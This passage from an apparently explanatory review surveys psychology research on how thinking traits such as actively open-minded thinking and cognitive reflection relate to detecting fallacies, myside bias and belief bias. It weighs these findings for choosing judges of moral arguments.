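| Faith in intuition | .71 | .27 | .14 | .16 | .07 |
| Cognitive reflection | .57 | −.29 | −.10 | −.13 | .04 (not significant) |
| Need for cognition | .77 | −.24 | −.05 (not significant) | about 0 (not significant) | −.10 |

Scientific reasoning and AOT were the strongest predictors, almost equal to each other and well ahead of cognitive reflection. *Open-minded and reflective thinking predicts reasoning and meta-reasoning* also reports that AOT predicted accuracy better than cognitive reflection did, although the task involved ratios rather than arguments. Intellectual humility, which seems similar to AOT, correlated at only −.10 with accepting fallacies. When Marin and colleagues added it to the analysis, people who described themselves as humbler were, if anything,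 slightly more accepting of fallacies than others with the same scores on the other measures. An organisation should not assume that any questionnaire about openness to correction can replace an AOT scale.

Even the best predictors had small practical effects. Participants' average fallacy ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.37 points on the five-point scale, so a weight of −.22 means that someone one standard deviation higher in AOT rated the fallacies about 0.08 points lower, other things being equal. The simple correlation of −.38 looks more useful for selection. If both scores follow bell curves, about 62% of the people in the top half on AOT would also be in the better half at rejecting fallacies, compared with 50% by chance.

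Need for cognition had no detectable unique effect. This result is fairly informative, because the sample was large and the confidence interval for the weight ran only from −.10 to 0. Enjoying thought may still help, since people who enjoy it may practise more and so become better at scientific reasoning. Adjusting for scientific reasoning would then hide part of the benefit. But an organisation that can give applicants several short tests would gain little by adding a test of need for cognition. Another drawback, though a small one, is that people with a higher need for cognition rated the other side's fallacies more harshly (a weight of −.10) but not those of their own side.

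### Attitudes compared with traits

Participants' attitudes towards a topic predicted their ratings of fallacies better than their cognitive traits did. Marin and colleagues ran ten analyses, one for the fallacies on each side of each of the five topics. On average, attitudes explained 21.0% of the variation in ratings, and cognitive traits explained another 7.4%. Participants gave an average rating of 2.63 to fallacies on their own side and 1.98 to those on the other side, even though the researchers had told them to be objective and consider only the quality of the justifications.

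When Marin and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over all fifty fallacies, the traits explained much more of the variation, 21.2% after accounting for age and familiarity with argumentation. The two results are compatible because half of the fallacies supported each topic and half opposed it, so a person who was too generous to one side was often too harsh to the other, and these errors partly cancelled out in the average. The average gives some indication of a person's usual standard, but a judge of moral reasoning has to evaluate one argument at a time, often on a topic they have strong views about. The figure of 7.4% is closer to that situation.

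The comparison somewhat understates how much the traits explain. Marin and colleagues entered attitudes into each analysis before the traits, so any variation that both could explain was attributed to attitudes. The two did overlap, because participants with higher scores on the cognitive measures tended to be more favourable towards the topics. Ratings of five fallacies are also less reliable than ratings of fifty, which limits how much of their variation any measure can explain.

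This overlap can mislead, as it does in the results for genetically modified food. AOT correlated at −.38 with accepting fallacious arguments against the food, but at .04 with accepting fallacious arguments for it. A test with only arguments against the food would have made AOT look like a good predictor of rejecting fallacies, partly because people high in AOT tend to like the technology. Any test for choosing judges should therefore have equal numbers of flawed arguments on each side.

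The relative importance of attitudes and traits also varied a lot. On average, attitudes explained 28.8% of the variation for fallacies against a topic but 13.2% for fallacies in favour. Even supporters of nuclear power were not much tempted by the five fallacies in favour of it, and for these, attitudes explained only 3.9% of the variation while traits explained 16.4%. Marin and colleagues do not know why these five arguments were different. With so few arguments in each set, the wording of one or two could make a large difference.

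A composite of four measures (AOT, cognitive reflection, scientific reasoning and low faith in intuition) correlated at −.39 on average with accepting fallacies on one's own side and at −.11 with accepting fallacies on the other side. People already reject the other side's bad arguments because they dislike the conclusions, so skill makes less difference there. The own-side correlation is encouraging, since judges are most likely to miss flaws in arguments they want to be right. But two of the four measures are not among the four traits usually considered for selection, and scientific reasoning had the largest unique effect on accepting own-side fallacies, so the CRT or an AOT scale alone would probably do less well.

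Some flaws were also much easier to see than others. On average, participants rated personal attacks 1.71, appeals to nature 2.19, circular arguments 2.41, appeals to ignorance 2.61 and slippery slopes 2.67. The cognitive measures were most consistently related to rejecting the two easiest types, personal attacks and appeals to nature. People can recognise these from their form, while the strength of a slippery slope argument depends on how likely the predicted consequence is. In the experiment by Deans-Browne and colleagues, 152 Americans rated appeals to authority as worse than arguments that contained a statement against their own conclusion, although the inconsistent arguments arguably had the more serious fault. There is less evidence that the traits help people detect inconsistencies and doubtful predictions, which a judge of long moral arguments will probably meet more often than personal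 attacks.

### Severity and the limits of the sample

Because Marin and colleagues scored only the fallacies, their results could reflect severity instead of skill. In Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri's experiment, people's severity changed even within a session. Participants in both groups became more willing in the second half to call arguments strong, whether or not they were, and this change was slightly larger among those who went by first impressions. If only the fallacies had been scored, the change would have looked like a loss of skill.

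A generally severe person should give lower ratings to fallacies on both sides, so the gap between −.39 and −.11 suggests that the composite measures more than severity. This evidence is weak because ratings of the other side's fallacies were already close to the bottom of the scale and could not fall much further. AOT's weights were almost equal on the two sides (−.18 and −.17). Marin and colleagues take this as a sign that open-minded people notice mistakes whichever side makes them, but general severity would produce the same pattern. The main reason to prefer their interpretation is that AOT also predicted good performance on the AET, where severity does not help. Ratings of the twenty strong arguments could test it directly. If people high in AOT rated those lower as well, severity would be the more likely explanation.

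Several of the scales were short and unreliable, which could have distorted the ranking. The cognitive reflection test, for example, had only five items. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the scale's reliability gives a rough estimate of what the correlation would be if the scale were perfectly reliable. The estimates are −.53 for scientific reasoning, −.47 for AOT, −.38 for cognitive reflection and −.27 for need for cognition, so the order stays the same. The true correlation for cognitive reflection may be stronger than the one observed, but poor measurement can't explain the weak correlation for need for cognition, which had the most reliable scale.

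Marin and colleagues did not measure intelligence, which is a bigger gap. They suggest that scientific reasoning and cognitive reflection may have helped people spot fallacies in arguments for their own side because both overlap with cognitive ability. They also did not measure prior knowledge, which affects how reasonable some of the items look.

The participants were also unusual. They were volunteers, most of whom received only a description of their thinking style in return, and about 79% had at least some university or college education. Their average AOT score was 4.23 out of 5. Correlations tend to shrink when nearly everyone scores high, and Marin and colleagues expect cognitive traits to matter more in a more varied sample. However, this kind of sample may be more relevant to choosing judges, because people who apply to evaluate moral arguments are likely to be educated and interested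 in thinking. A test for choosing judges therefore has to find differences among people already fairly similar.

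## Experiments on agreement with the conclusion

A judge of moral arguments has to recognise a bad argument even when they agree with its conclusion. This is evidently hard, since participants' attitudes predicted their ratings better than their traits did in the Finnish fallacy study. Psychologists call the problem myside bias, which Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) define in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* as evaluating evidence, generating evidence and testing hypotheses in a way that favours one's own prior opinions and attitudes. A person can have this bias and still be sensitive to quality, like Anna in the AET example, who gave a lot of weight to both argument quality and her agreement with the conclusion. An organisation would therefore want to know whether people who do well on ability tests or AOT scales are also less biased.

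### How researchers measure myside bias

One design gives all participants the same description of a study's methods but reverses the result for half of them. Half might read that reoffending fell in prisons with longer sentences, and the other half that it rose. If supporters of long sentences rate the study higher when reoffending fell, and opponents rate it higher when reoffending rose, the methods can't explain the difference. The design doesn't need an answer key, which is a big advantage in ethics. But if each participant reads only one version, researchers can measure how biased a group is, not how biased each person is.

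In other studies, each person judges arguments on both sides. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Hietanen wrote 48 short arguments, 16 each about the death penalty, compensation for phishing victims and the urgency of climate measures. For each issue, half of the arguments were strong and half weak, and half supported the proposal and half opposed it. Participants classified each argument as strong or weak and gave their own views at the end. They made more errors when the right answer conflicted with their views, as when an argument for their own side was weak, than when it fit their views.

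Researchers can also ask people to write down reasons for and against a proposal, and then count them. Someone who lists six reasons for her own side and two for the other has a bias score of four. This is easy to do, but the score partly depends on which arguments she has come across. Also, a person who rarely thinks of objections may still judge them fairly when someone else raises them.

### The weak link to intelligence and open-mindedness

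Stanovich, West and Toplak conclude that the size of the bias has very little relation to intelligence across a wide variety of study designs. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, students with higher IQs were no less likely to process information from an egocentric perspective. Students vary less in intelligence than the general public, which shrinks correlations, but probably not by enough to hide a strong relationship. If their spread were 70% of the public's, a correlation of −.20 in the public would be about −.14 among students.

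Myside bias is one of several biases with a weak link to intelligence. The same article lists framing effects and base-rate neglect as quite independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a problem. These participants cannot notice the comparison the researchers are making, so intelligent people may have little chance to use their ability. Some of the null results for myside bias could have the same cause.

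The results for AOT are more surprising, because AOT scales predict performance on most other reasoning tasks. Stanovich and Toplak review an experiment in which people gave more reasons for their own position than against it, on several issues. The size of this bias was unrelated to AOT, dogmatism or need for cognition. Another experiment measured bias in both generating arguments and evaluating evidence, and neither kind correlated significantly with AOT or need for cognition. A separate group led by Stenhouse also found no relationship between AOT and bias in ratings of argument strength. Some theorists define AOT as a set of dispositions for avoiding myside bias. Stanovich and Toplak call the findings an "embarrassment" to this view, and admit that their own account of AOT does not fit the findings well either.

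They suggest that the explanation is how strongly people hold the beliefs involved. The belief that health care is the second largest item in the American federal budget is testable, and someone who is wrong about it can look it up. They call the belief that Americans spend too much on health care a distal belief, because facts can make it more or less plausible but can't verify it. Distal beliefs often express people's values and easily become convictions, which people hold with emotional commitment. AOT does predict who avoids belief bias, which concerns testable beliefs. Myside bias mainly concerns convictions, where AOT may not be strong enough to help. Jonathan Baron similarly suggests that people may sincerely endorse open-mindedness on a questionnaire and practise it in most domains, but fail to practise it where they are strongly committed to a view.

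If this is right, AOT scales will be least useful for moral arguments, which matter most here. Attitudes rooted in moral judgments are especially likely to become convictions, so an evaluator's AOT score may better predict how she handles an argument about statistics than one about abortion.

Resisting one's own side may also not require much reflection. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Hietanen found that when participants' views conflicted with the right answer, correct responses took practically as long as errors, and the mouse paths showed about as much hesitation. As with the textbook fallacies, there is therefore less reason to expect the CRT to identify the people who get these items right. Nearly a quarter of all responses took a second or less, which is hardly enough time to read an argument, but removing them changed none of the conclusions.

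### Sensitivity and bias in judgments of factual claims

The most informative test of the traits is *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025), which measured sensitivity and bias in the same people. In each of its two studies, participants judged 80 statements true or false. Half of the statements were true, and among both the true and the false statements, half favoured each side. The first study used political headlines and had 274 American participants (141 Democrats and 133 Republicans). The second used statements about COVID-19 vaccines and had 222 participants, mostly British (122 who favoured the vaccines and 100 who opposed them).

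Participants also completed 15 individual-difference measures. These included a seven-item CRT with four non-numerical problems, the 13-item AOT scale, the Big Five personality traits, and measures of intellectual humility, self-esteem, narcissism and conspiracy mentality (a general tendency to suspect secret plots). They did not include need for cognition or numeracy.

Sensitivity was d′, with true statements in place of strong arguments. Hubeny and colleagues measured myside bias as the difference between a person's two thresholds:

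bias = c(other side) − c(own side)

A positive bias score means the person accepts claims more readily when they favour her own side. The average score for the headlines was 0.66. With that study's average sensitivity (0.52) and overall threshold (0.38), the model implies that a typical participant would accept about 38% of false headlines that favoured her side and 17% of those that favoured the other. Bias also helped predict who accepted false claims, even when the researchers calculated it from half of the statements and used it to predict answers to the rest.

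The table gives the correlations for some of the measures. Those beyond about ±.12 for headlines and ±.13 for vaccines are statistically significant.

| Measure | Sensitivity, headlines | Sensitivity, vaccines | Bias, headlines | Bias, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | .30 | .32 | .11 | −.12 |
| AOT | .28 | .37 | .13 | −.12 |
| Intellectual humility | .10 | .07 | −.09 | −.08 |
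| Openness | .03 | −.02 | .19 | .08 |
| Need to evaluate | −.02 | −.24 | .09 | .16 |
| Conspiracy mentality | −.14 | −.48 | .01 | .26 |

Cognitive reflection and AOT were associated with greater sensitivity in both studies, but none of the 15 measures was reliably related to bias. In the headline study, people high in AOT were slightly more biased, though this association fell to only .05 when the researchers controlled for party. In the vaccine study, reflective or open-minded people could be somewhat less biased, because with 222 people the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −.12 runs from about −.25 to .01. Even a correlation of −.25 would be little use for choosing individuals.

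The measures did not reliably predict bias, although Hubeny and colleagues had expected ten of them to. They had reasoned, for example, that people with high self-esteem would have less need to protect their cherished beliefs, and that intellectually humble people would hold their beliefs less firmly. The measures did not reliably predict overall leniency either. A trait test would therefore do little to identify people who accept too much, whether in general or from their own side.

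A further analysis suggested that cognitive reflection, AOT, conspiracy mentality and receptivity to profound-sounding nonsense predict sensitivity mostly through one general factor, called reflective open-mindedness. The individual measures' contributions beyond this factor did not replicate across the two studies. This is some evidence for combining the CRT and an AOT scale, although Svedholm-Häkkinen warned against doing so because people can be high in one and low in the other. But the outcome here was how well people told true claims from false ones, and the combination might predict other outcomes less well.

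Both studies used factual claims, not arguments. Participants answered to the best of their knowledge, so someone who remembered the news could do well without reasoning. A judge of arguments may know that every premise is true and still have to decide whether the conclusion follows. The correlations for sensitivity may therefore be higher or lower for moral arguments. The result for bias is easier to extend to moral arguments because it agrees with the earlier experiments on arguments.

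### Everyday political arguments

*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2025) reports three experiments comparing how much people's opinions and an argument's quality affect how they rate it. Participants first said how true or false they thought eight political claims were, such as that abortion should be legal. They then rated the quality of one argument about each claim. In the first two experiments, the good arguments gave strong statistical or causal evidence, and the bad ones relied on circular reasoning or on appeals to authority, popularity or tradition.

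Participants rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but their own beliefs affected the ratings more. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), a news account of the experiments, puts the effect of belief in the first experiment at roughly three times that of quality. People who have just stated an opinion might think they should use it when rating the arguments, so in the second experiment half of the participants rated the arguments before reporting their beliefs. The order made no apparent difference.

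The third experiment included arguments with inconsistent evidence, some for the conclusion and some against it. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions had essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred the version whose conclusion matched their politics. This design is close to reversing the direction of the evidence, and it is hard to argue that one side had better arguments when the sentences were so similar. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, found a similar pattern among 840 British adults, who rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their attitudes towards immigrants.

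The claim that belief outweighs quality is easy to misread because it compares the largest possible difference in belief with the difference between two kinds of argument. In a later replication with 112 Americans, good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones on a six-point scale (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025, *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*). Each extra point of agreement with the conclusion, on a seven-point scale, raised the rating by 0.20, so the strongest supporters rated arguments 1.2 points higher than the strongest opponents did, nearly twice the effect of quality. But for readers only one point apart in their beliefs, quality had more than three times the effect of belief, and the two effects were equal only for readers 3.4 points apart.

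The ratio also depends on the materials. Making the bad arguments worse would increase the effect of quality, and using milder topics would probably reduce the effect of belief. The ratio therefore doesn't describe how people reason in general, and it can't be applied to moral arguments written by an AI system, because the flaws in those arguments may be much less obvious.

In the replication, belief in the conclusion did not detectably change the gap in ratings between good and inconsistent arguments. Supporters of a conclusion rated both kinds higher than opponents did, but both groups marked down inconsistency by about the same amount. This fits the model in Hubeny and colleagues' studies, in which agreement lowers the threshold for accepting a claim, and that threshold is separate from sensitivity to argument quality. If this holds, a biased evaluator could still rank two arguments for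 the same conclusion fairly well while being unfair to arguments for the other side.

However, this finding depends on the method of analysis. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) also converted the ratings into yes-or-no judgments and applied signal detection theory. In that analysis, the stronger participants' beliefs were, the better they distinguished good arguments from bad ones. Deans-Browne and Singmann suspect that the two analyses gave different results because they rest on different assumptions about how belief and ratings are related. An organisation therefore shouldn't assume that people without strong views are better judges.

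### Whether bias scores are too unreliable

The absence of correlations could be a measurement problem. A bias score is a difference between two scores, and differences are often less reliable than the scores they come from. If the two scores have equal spread, reliabilities rxx and ryy, and a correlation of rxy with each other, the reliability of the difference is

((rxx + ryy)/2 − rxy)/(1 − rxy)

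Suppose people's ratings of own-side arguments and of other-side arguments each have a reliability of .80, and the two correlate at .50. The difference between them then has a reliability of (.80 − .50)/(1 − .50) = .60. It is less reliable than either rating because subtraction removes what the two ratings share, such as general leniency, but keeps the random error in both. If they correlated at .70, the reliability would be only .33.

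This would weaken a correlation with AOT without removing it. If the true correlation were −.30, and the reliabilities were .60 for the bias score and .84 for the AOT scale, the observed correlation would be about −.21. A study with a few hundred participants would usually detect a correlation of that size.

The explanation fits Hubeny and colleagues' results poorly. Their bias scores had reliabilities of .75 for headlines and .70 for vaccines, so the difference scores were not especially noisy. Sensitivity is also a difference score, z(H) − z(F), and its reliability for headlines was .68, lower than that of bias. Yet cognitive reflection and AOT were associated with sensitivity and not with lower bias. Correcting for unreliability changes the results only slightly. For vaccines, it moves AOT's correlation with bias from −.12 to −.16 and its correlation with sensitivity from .37 to .45.

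Unreliability is a better explanation for studies with few items. By the standard formula for shortening a test, cutting the headline task from 80 statements to eight would lower the reliability of its bias score from .75 to about .23. A true correlation of −.30 with AOT would then show up as −.13, which a small study would easily miss. This may explain some of the earlier null results. Anyone who tried to measure an applicant's bias directly with a handful of arguments would face the same problem.

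### Whether the bias belongs to issues

Stanovich and Toplak offer an explanation that fits the evidence better. People who show a lot of myside bias on one issue do not tend to show a lot on another, but some beliefs reliably produce more of it than others. The bias may therefore depend more on the belief than on the person, because beliefs differ in how well they resist contrary ideas. A person might be fair about nuclear power but strongly biased about abortion, and in that case no general questionnaire could predict her bias on both.

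This is compatible with the good reliability of Hubeny and colleagues' scores. Each study's statements were all about one area, so a person's bias could be consistent across vaccine statements without extending to other topics. The researchers leave open whether bias is specific to a domain or depends on traits they did not measure. Their studies can't show which is true, because different people took part in each. A direct test would measure the same people's bias on many issues, with enough arguments per issue to get reliable scores, and check whether the scores correlate.

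The results for conspiracy mentality show how the effect of people's opinions on an issue can be mistaken for the effect of a trait. Conspiracy mentality correlated at .26 with bias about vaccines, but the correlation disappeared (−.05) when the researchers controlled for attitudes towards the vaccines. One side, presumably the opponents, must have scored higher on both conspiracy mentality and bias. An organisation that saw only the first correlation might reject people high in conspiracy mentality as biased, when it would really be selecting by opinion on vaccines.

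Marin and colleagues' fallacy study is a partial exception, since people who scored higher on its composite of traits showed a smaller gap between own-side and other-side ratings. By contrast, according to the claim known as motivated numeracy, people with more numerical skill read political data in a more polarized way. Some disagreement like this is expected if bias depends on the issue and the task. A low bias score on arguments about vaccines is weak evidence that someone will be fair about euthanasia, and asking for their opinion on euthanasia may be more informative.

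### When prior belief is a reasonable guide

So far, any influence of opinion has counted as a bias, but some of it may be reasonable. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues point to a 2007 model by Hahn and Oaksford in which prior beliefs should have a sizable effect on how good an argument seems. The model is Bayesian, meaning that it describes belief in terms of probabilities that people update on evidence. For a claim H and evidence E, the rule for updating is

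odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E given H)/P(E given not H)

The last term, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim. Two people who start with different odds should end up with different odds, even if they agree entirely about the evidence. Their different starting odds are enough to justify disagreement about the conclusion, but not about the quality of the argument.

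Readers can reasonably disagree about an argument's quality when they have to decide whether to trust its evidence. Suppose two readers see an argument that relies on an unfamiliar report, and each thinks there is an 80% chance that the report is reliable. A reliable report would support the claim if and only if the claim is true, while an unreliable one is as likely to support it as not. The first reader was 90% sure of the claim beforehand, and the second only 10% sure. When they learn that the report supports the claim, the first should become 88% confident that it is reliable and the second only 44%. Neither has made a mistake, although the first will rate the argument much higher. People often and sensibly reason this way when they distrust a study that contradicts everything else they know.

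Moral arguments leave even more room for this. Everyday arguments usually leave a premise unstated, and readers who accept the conclusion are more likely to accept that premise too. A reader who thinks a fetus has no right to life can rate an argument that assumes this right as unsound without being careless. Stanovich and Toplak give other reasons to doubt that all myside thinking is irrational. They cite theories that consider the advantages and disadvantages of holding a belief, and models in which projecting prior knowledge onto new evidence is rational in many circumstances.

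But the Bayesian defence doesn't cover everything. In the experiments on everyday arguments, the inconsistent texts had the same sentences in both versions. A left-leaning reader could reasonably find the left-leaning sentences more credible, and so think the text favours her conclusion, but that wouldn't justify overlooking that the argument undercuts itself, which it did equally in both versions. In the replication, where participants were told to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion, supporters noticed the flaw but still gave the argument a higher rating. It is not clear how much of the higher rating came from trusting the premises and how much from liking the conclusion.

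The Bayesian account also doesn't explain who is more biased. If myside bias came only from firm prior beliefs, people who hold their beliefs loosely should have less of it. Hubeny and colleagues tested this with intellectual humility, AOT and openness, and found that none of them was reliably related to the bias. They accept that the links may be too weak to detect, since a person can be humble in general but certain about vaccines.

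Counting a prior belief twice is always a mistake. Suppose an evaluator starts with odds of 4 to 1 that euthanasia is permissible and reads an argument that gives no support either way. Her odds should stay the same. If she credits the argument with a likelihood ratio of 2 merely because she agrees with its conclusion, her odds rise to 8 to 1, and after three such arguments they are 32 to 1. An opponent who makes the same mistake moves equally far in the other direction, so worthless arguments increase their disagreement. An evaluator who rejects an argument for a good reason can usually name the premise or source she doubts. Asking evaluators to do this would not remove the bias, since people are good at finding objections to what they dislike, but it would give others something specific to check.

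## Logic problems with moral and political conclusions

People who let their opinions influence how they rate an everyday argument aren't always making a mistake, because they may have good reason to doubt a premise. In logic problems, such doubts are irrelevant because researchers tell participants to assume that the premises are true and to decide only whether the conclusion follows. Participants who are still more likely to accept conclusions they already believe are making an error, which psychologists call belief bias.

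### The four kinds of problem

Most of these problems are syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The table gives four about assisted dying, sorted for a reader who thinks it is permissible.

| | Conclusion the reader accepts | Conclusion the reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All treatments that relieve suffering are permissible. Assisted dying is a treatment that relieves suffering. So assisted dying is permissible. | All treatments that shorten life are wrong. Assisted dying is a treatment that shortens life. So assisted dying is wrong. |
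| Invalid | All permissible treatments relieve suffering. Assisted dying is a treatment that relieves suffering. So assisted dying is permissible. | All wrong treatments shorten life. Assisted dying is a treatment that shortens life. So assisted dying is wrong. |

The invalid arguments fail because their first premise is the converse of the one that would support the conclusion. Even if all permissible treatments relieve suffering, some treatments that relieve suffering could be impermissible.

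Researchers can detect this reader's bias from her answers on the valid argument against assisted dying and the invalid argument for it, because her opinion conflicts with the logic in both. If she answered by opinion alone, she would get these two wrong and the other two right. An opponent of assisted dying who did the same would get the other two wrong, so researchers need conclusions on both sides of an issue.

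Evans, Barston and Pollard gave the classic demonstration in 1983 that people accept believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones, whether or not the conclusions follow. Trippas, Pennycook and colleagues found the same in *Better but still biased* (2015), which tested 191 Canadian students with conclusions such as "some cats are not animals". The students accepted 84% of valid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 63% when it was unbelievable. For invalid arguments, the figures were 61% and 33%. The students therefore accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions almost as often as valid arguments for unbelievable ones.

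Two indices summarise the four numbers:

logic = VB + VU − IB − IU = 0.53

belief = VB + IB − VU − IU = 0.49

Accuracy depends on both:

accuracy when belief and logic conflict = 0.5 + (logic − belief)/4

accuracy when they agree = 0.5 + (logic + belief)/4

These students were right 51% of the time when the two conflicted and 76% of the time when they agreed. The formulas also show that accuracy on conflict problems is an ambiguous measure of fairness, because it rises both when a person gets better at logic and when she becomes less biased. Researchers need both conflict and agreement problems to tell which has happened.

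### Political and moral conclusions

Belief bias should push liberals and conservatives in opposite directions on political conclusions, whereas it pushes everyone the same way on the cats problem because everyone agrees that cats are animals. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) tested this in three studies in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*. In the first, 924 visitors to a research website judged 16 syllogisms and got 73% right. With each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point scale, participants were about 4 percentage points more likely to accept a conservative conclusion and 4 points less likely to accept a liberal one. The pattern was similar for valid and invalid arguments.

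The second study gave 1,489 people some training in logic, then problems in everyday language. In one problem, a judge thinks that people have a right to kill any living thing that isn't a person. She also thinks that fetuses are persons, and concludes that nobody has a right to kill them. Her reasoning is invalid, since her first belief concerns only things that are not persons. Participants got 53% of such problems right, hardly better than guessing. In the third study, 1,109 American liberals and conservatives got 56% right. The two sides did equally well on non-political problems, so a general difference in logical skill can't explain why they disagreed about the political ones.

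Gampa and colleagues describe the bias as modest. Their estimates for the second study imply that a moderately liberal or moderately conservative person rated arguments for their own side roughly 0.3 points higher on a six-point scale than arguments for the other side. That is about half the effect of validity, which raised ratings by about 0.66 points and was the only thing that should have affected them. Both liberals and conservatives showed the bias, but Gampa and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups because the conclusions were probably not equally divisive for them.

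Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues (2023), in *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning*, found that liberals and conservatives favored their own side's arguments to a fairly similar degree in three American samples of 141, 192 and 439 people. Participants judged 24 syllogisms, half of them on gun control, capital punishment, immigration, abortion, health care and same-sex marriage. A made-up word linked the premises, as in "All abortions are mibs. All mibs are a personal choice." In the largest sample, very liberal participants accepted 87% of valid arguments for their own side and 74% of those for the other. For very conservative participants, the figures were 91% and 74%. Both groups rejected only 40% of invalid arguments for their own side, while liberals rejected 52% and conservatives 59% of those for the other. These two groups had only about 40 people each, but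 the pattern held across the political range.

Leniency caused more of the errors than bias did, since these participants accepted invalid arguments almost half the time even when the arguments supported the other side. The researchers had already excluded 59 people who gave the same answer to every problem.

Half the people in the largest sample could double their pay by answering everything correctly. They averaged 16.3 correct answers out of 24, compared with 15.8 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bonus also had no detectable effect on the bias. This is some evidence against the idea that people see the right answer but choose the one that favours their side. It also suggests that an organisation can't remove the bias just by paying evaluators for accuracy.

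The results outside the United States are similar. Keller and colleagues tested 95 German students, nearly all of them environmentalists, who rejected 48% of invalid arguments for environmentalist conclusions and 65% of invalid arguments against them. Julia Aspernäs and two colleagues gave problems on eight issues, including asylum and private health care, to a representative sample of 1,005 Swedes. *New research demonstrates that political ideology can taint logical reasoning* (Dolan, 2022) reports that left-leaning and right-leaning participants both did worse when the correct answer did not suit their ideology. The bias was clearest on heated issues such as climate change and gender-neutral education.

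Two studies used more plainly moral conclusions. Vladimíra Čavojová and her colleagues gave 36 syllogisms, some neutral and some about abortion, to 387 people in Slovakia and Poland, mostly students. Jarrett (2018) reports in *"My-side bias" makes it difficult for us to see the logic* that participants had trouble accepting valid arguments against their views and rejecting invalid arguments for them. The effect was again modest. It seemed larger among people with more pro-life attitudes, and it was also larger among people with some training or experience in logic. The researchers do not know why, and people who choose to study logic may differ from others in many ways, but a course in logic evidently does not guarantee fairness.

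The bias was much larger in a study of sexual violence. In *Prior beliefs impair logical reasoning about syllogisms on sexual violence*, Aslanov, Tobar-Henríquez and Guerra (2025) gave 104 people, mostly young women, arguments that either condemned such violence or excused it. Participants accepted 95% of valid arguments that condemned it but only 54% of valid arguments that excused it. For invalid arguments, the figures were 73% and 32%. By the formulas above, and assuming that most participants condemned the violence, they were right 82% of the time when their moral views favored the right answer and 41% when their views did not.

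This gap arose mostly because participants were reluctant to accept the repugnant conclusions. They accepted neutral conclusions, such as that all brown mice are small, about as readily as conclusions that condemned the violence (93% if valid and 73% if invalid). An evaluator of moral reasoning may therefore judge arguments for ordinary conclusions as she usually would, but wrongly reject the logic of an argument because its conclusion is shocking. Philosophers often derive a shocking conclusion on purpose to show that a premise must be false, and she would miss the point of such an argument.

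Aslanov and colleagues expected scores on a general sexism questionnaire to predict these errors, but the scores did not. In an exploratory analysis, agreement with the particular conclusion did predict them. This fits the earlier evidence that the bias depends on the issue, and it is another reason to ask evaluators for their views on the specific question they will judge.

### Who resists belief bias

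Trippas and colleagues separate better logic from less bias most clearly. They measured what they call analytic cognitive style, the willingness to think a problem through, with the CRT and two other tests that have tempting wrong answers. They measured cognitive ability with a numeracy test, a vocabulary test and probability problems without tempting wrong answers. The students also said how confident they were in each answer, so the researchers could use signal detection to estimate sensitivity and bias instead of relying on raw acceptance rates.

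Style and ability each predicted better logic, even after the researchers controlled for the other. But when the analysis included both, only style predicted less belief bias. The table shows how often students who scored in the upper and lower halves on style accepted each kind of argument.

| Argument | Upper half on style | Lower half on style |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 81% | 86% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 75% | 53% |
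| Invalid, believable | 53% | 69% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 31% | 35% |

Both halves were right about 75% of the time when belief and logic agreed. When belief and logic conflicted, the upper half was right 61% of the time and the lower half 42%. The upper half scored 0.72 on the logic index and 0.28 on the belief index, while the lower half scored 0.35 and 0.67.

Even so, the more analytic students were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion was believable. They accepted valid arguments 44 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, but only 28 points more often when it was believable. For the less analytic students, the differences were 18 and 17 points. Trippas and colleagues suggest that analytic people become sceptical when a conclusion looks doubtful, and so become good at finding flaws in arguments for things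 they disbelieve. The more analytic students still accepted over half of the invalid arguments for things they believed. In a judge, this error is more dangerous than misjudging an argument for something she disbelieves, because she feels no doubt that would prompt her to check the argument.

Two features of the tests may also have exaggerated the advantage of style over ability. The ability tests had only three numeracy problems and ten vocabulary items, so controlling for them probably didn't remove all the differences in ability. And one of the style tests resembled the outcome, because it included problems in which a stereotype suggests one answer and the numbers support another. People who resist stereotypes would be expected to resist other beliefs too.

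It would also be hard to score individuals this way. Each student judged 64 problems, which covered 16 forms of syllogism four times each with different content. With that many problems, the gap in one person's accuracy between conflict and non-conflict problems has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. With only 16 problems, the standard error is about 23 points, roughly as large as the average bias in this sample.

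The advantage of reflective people is less certain when the conclusions are political. Some theorists expect reflective people to be more biased, because they can use their skill to defend their side. In *Ideological belief bias with political syllogisms*, Calvillo, Swan and Rutchick (2020) tested this in two experiments with the CRT and found that cognitive reflection did not magnify the bias. Keller and colleagues add that participants with higher reflection scores did better on the syllogisms overall, but were no less affected by ideology. Reflection is still useful in a judge, because better logic leads to fewer mistakes on conflict problems even if her bias stays the same.

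In the Swedish study, reflection was associated with higher accuracy on every kind of problem among left-leaning participants. Among right-leaning participants, it was associated with higher accuracy when the correct answer suited the left but not when it suited the right, so the accuracy gap between these two kinds of problem narrowed. This looks like less bias, but only among right-leaning participants, and the statistical evidence for it was weak. Aslanov and colleagues report that reflection moderated the bias in judgments of arguments that excused sexual violence. However, their analysis tested whether reflection mattered differently for valid and invalid arguments, not whether it weakened the influence of agreement, so it isn't good evidence of less bias either.

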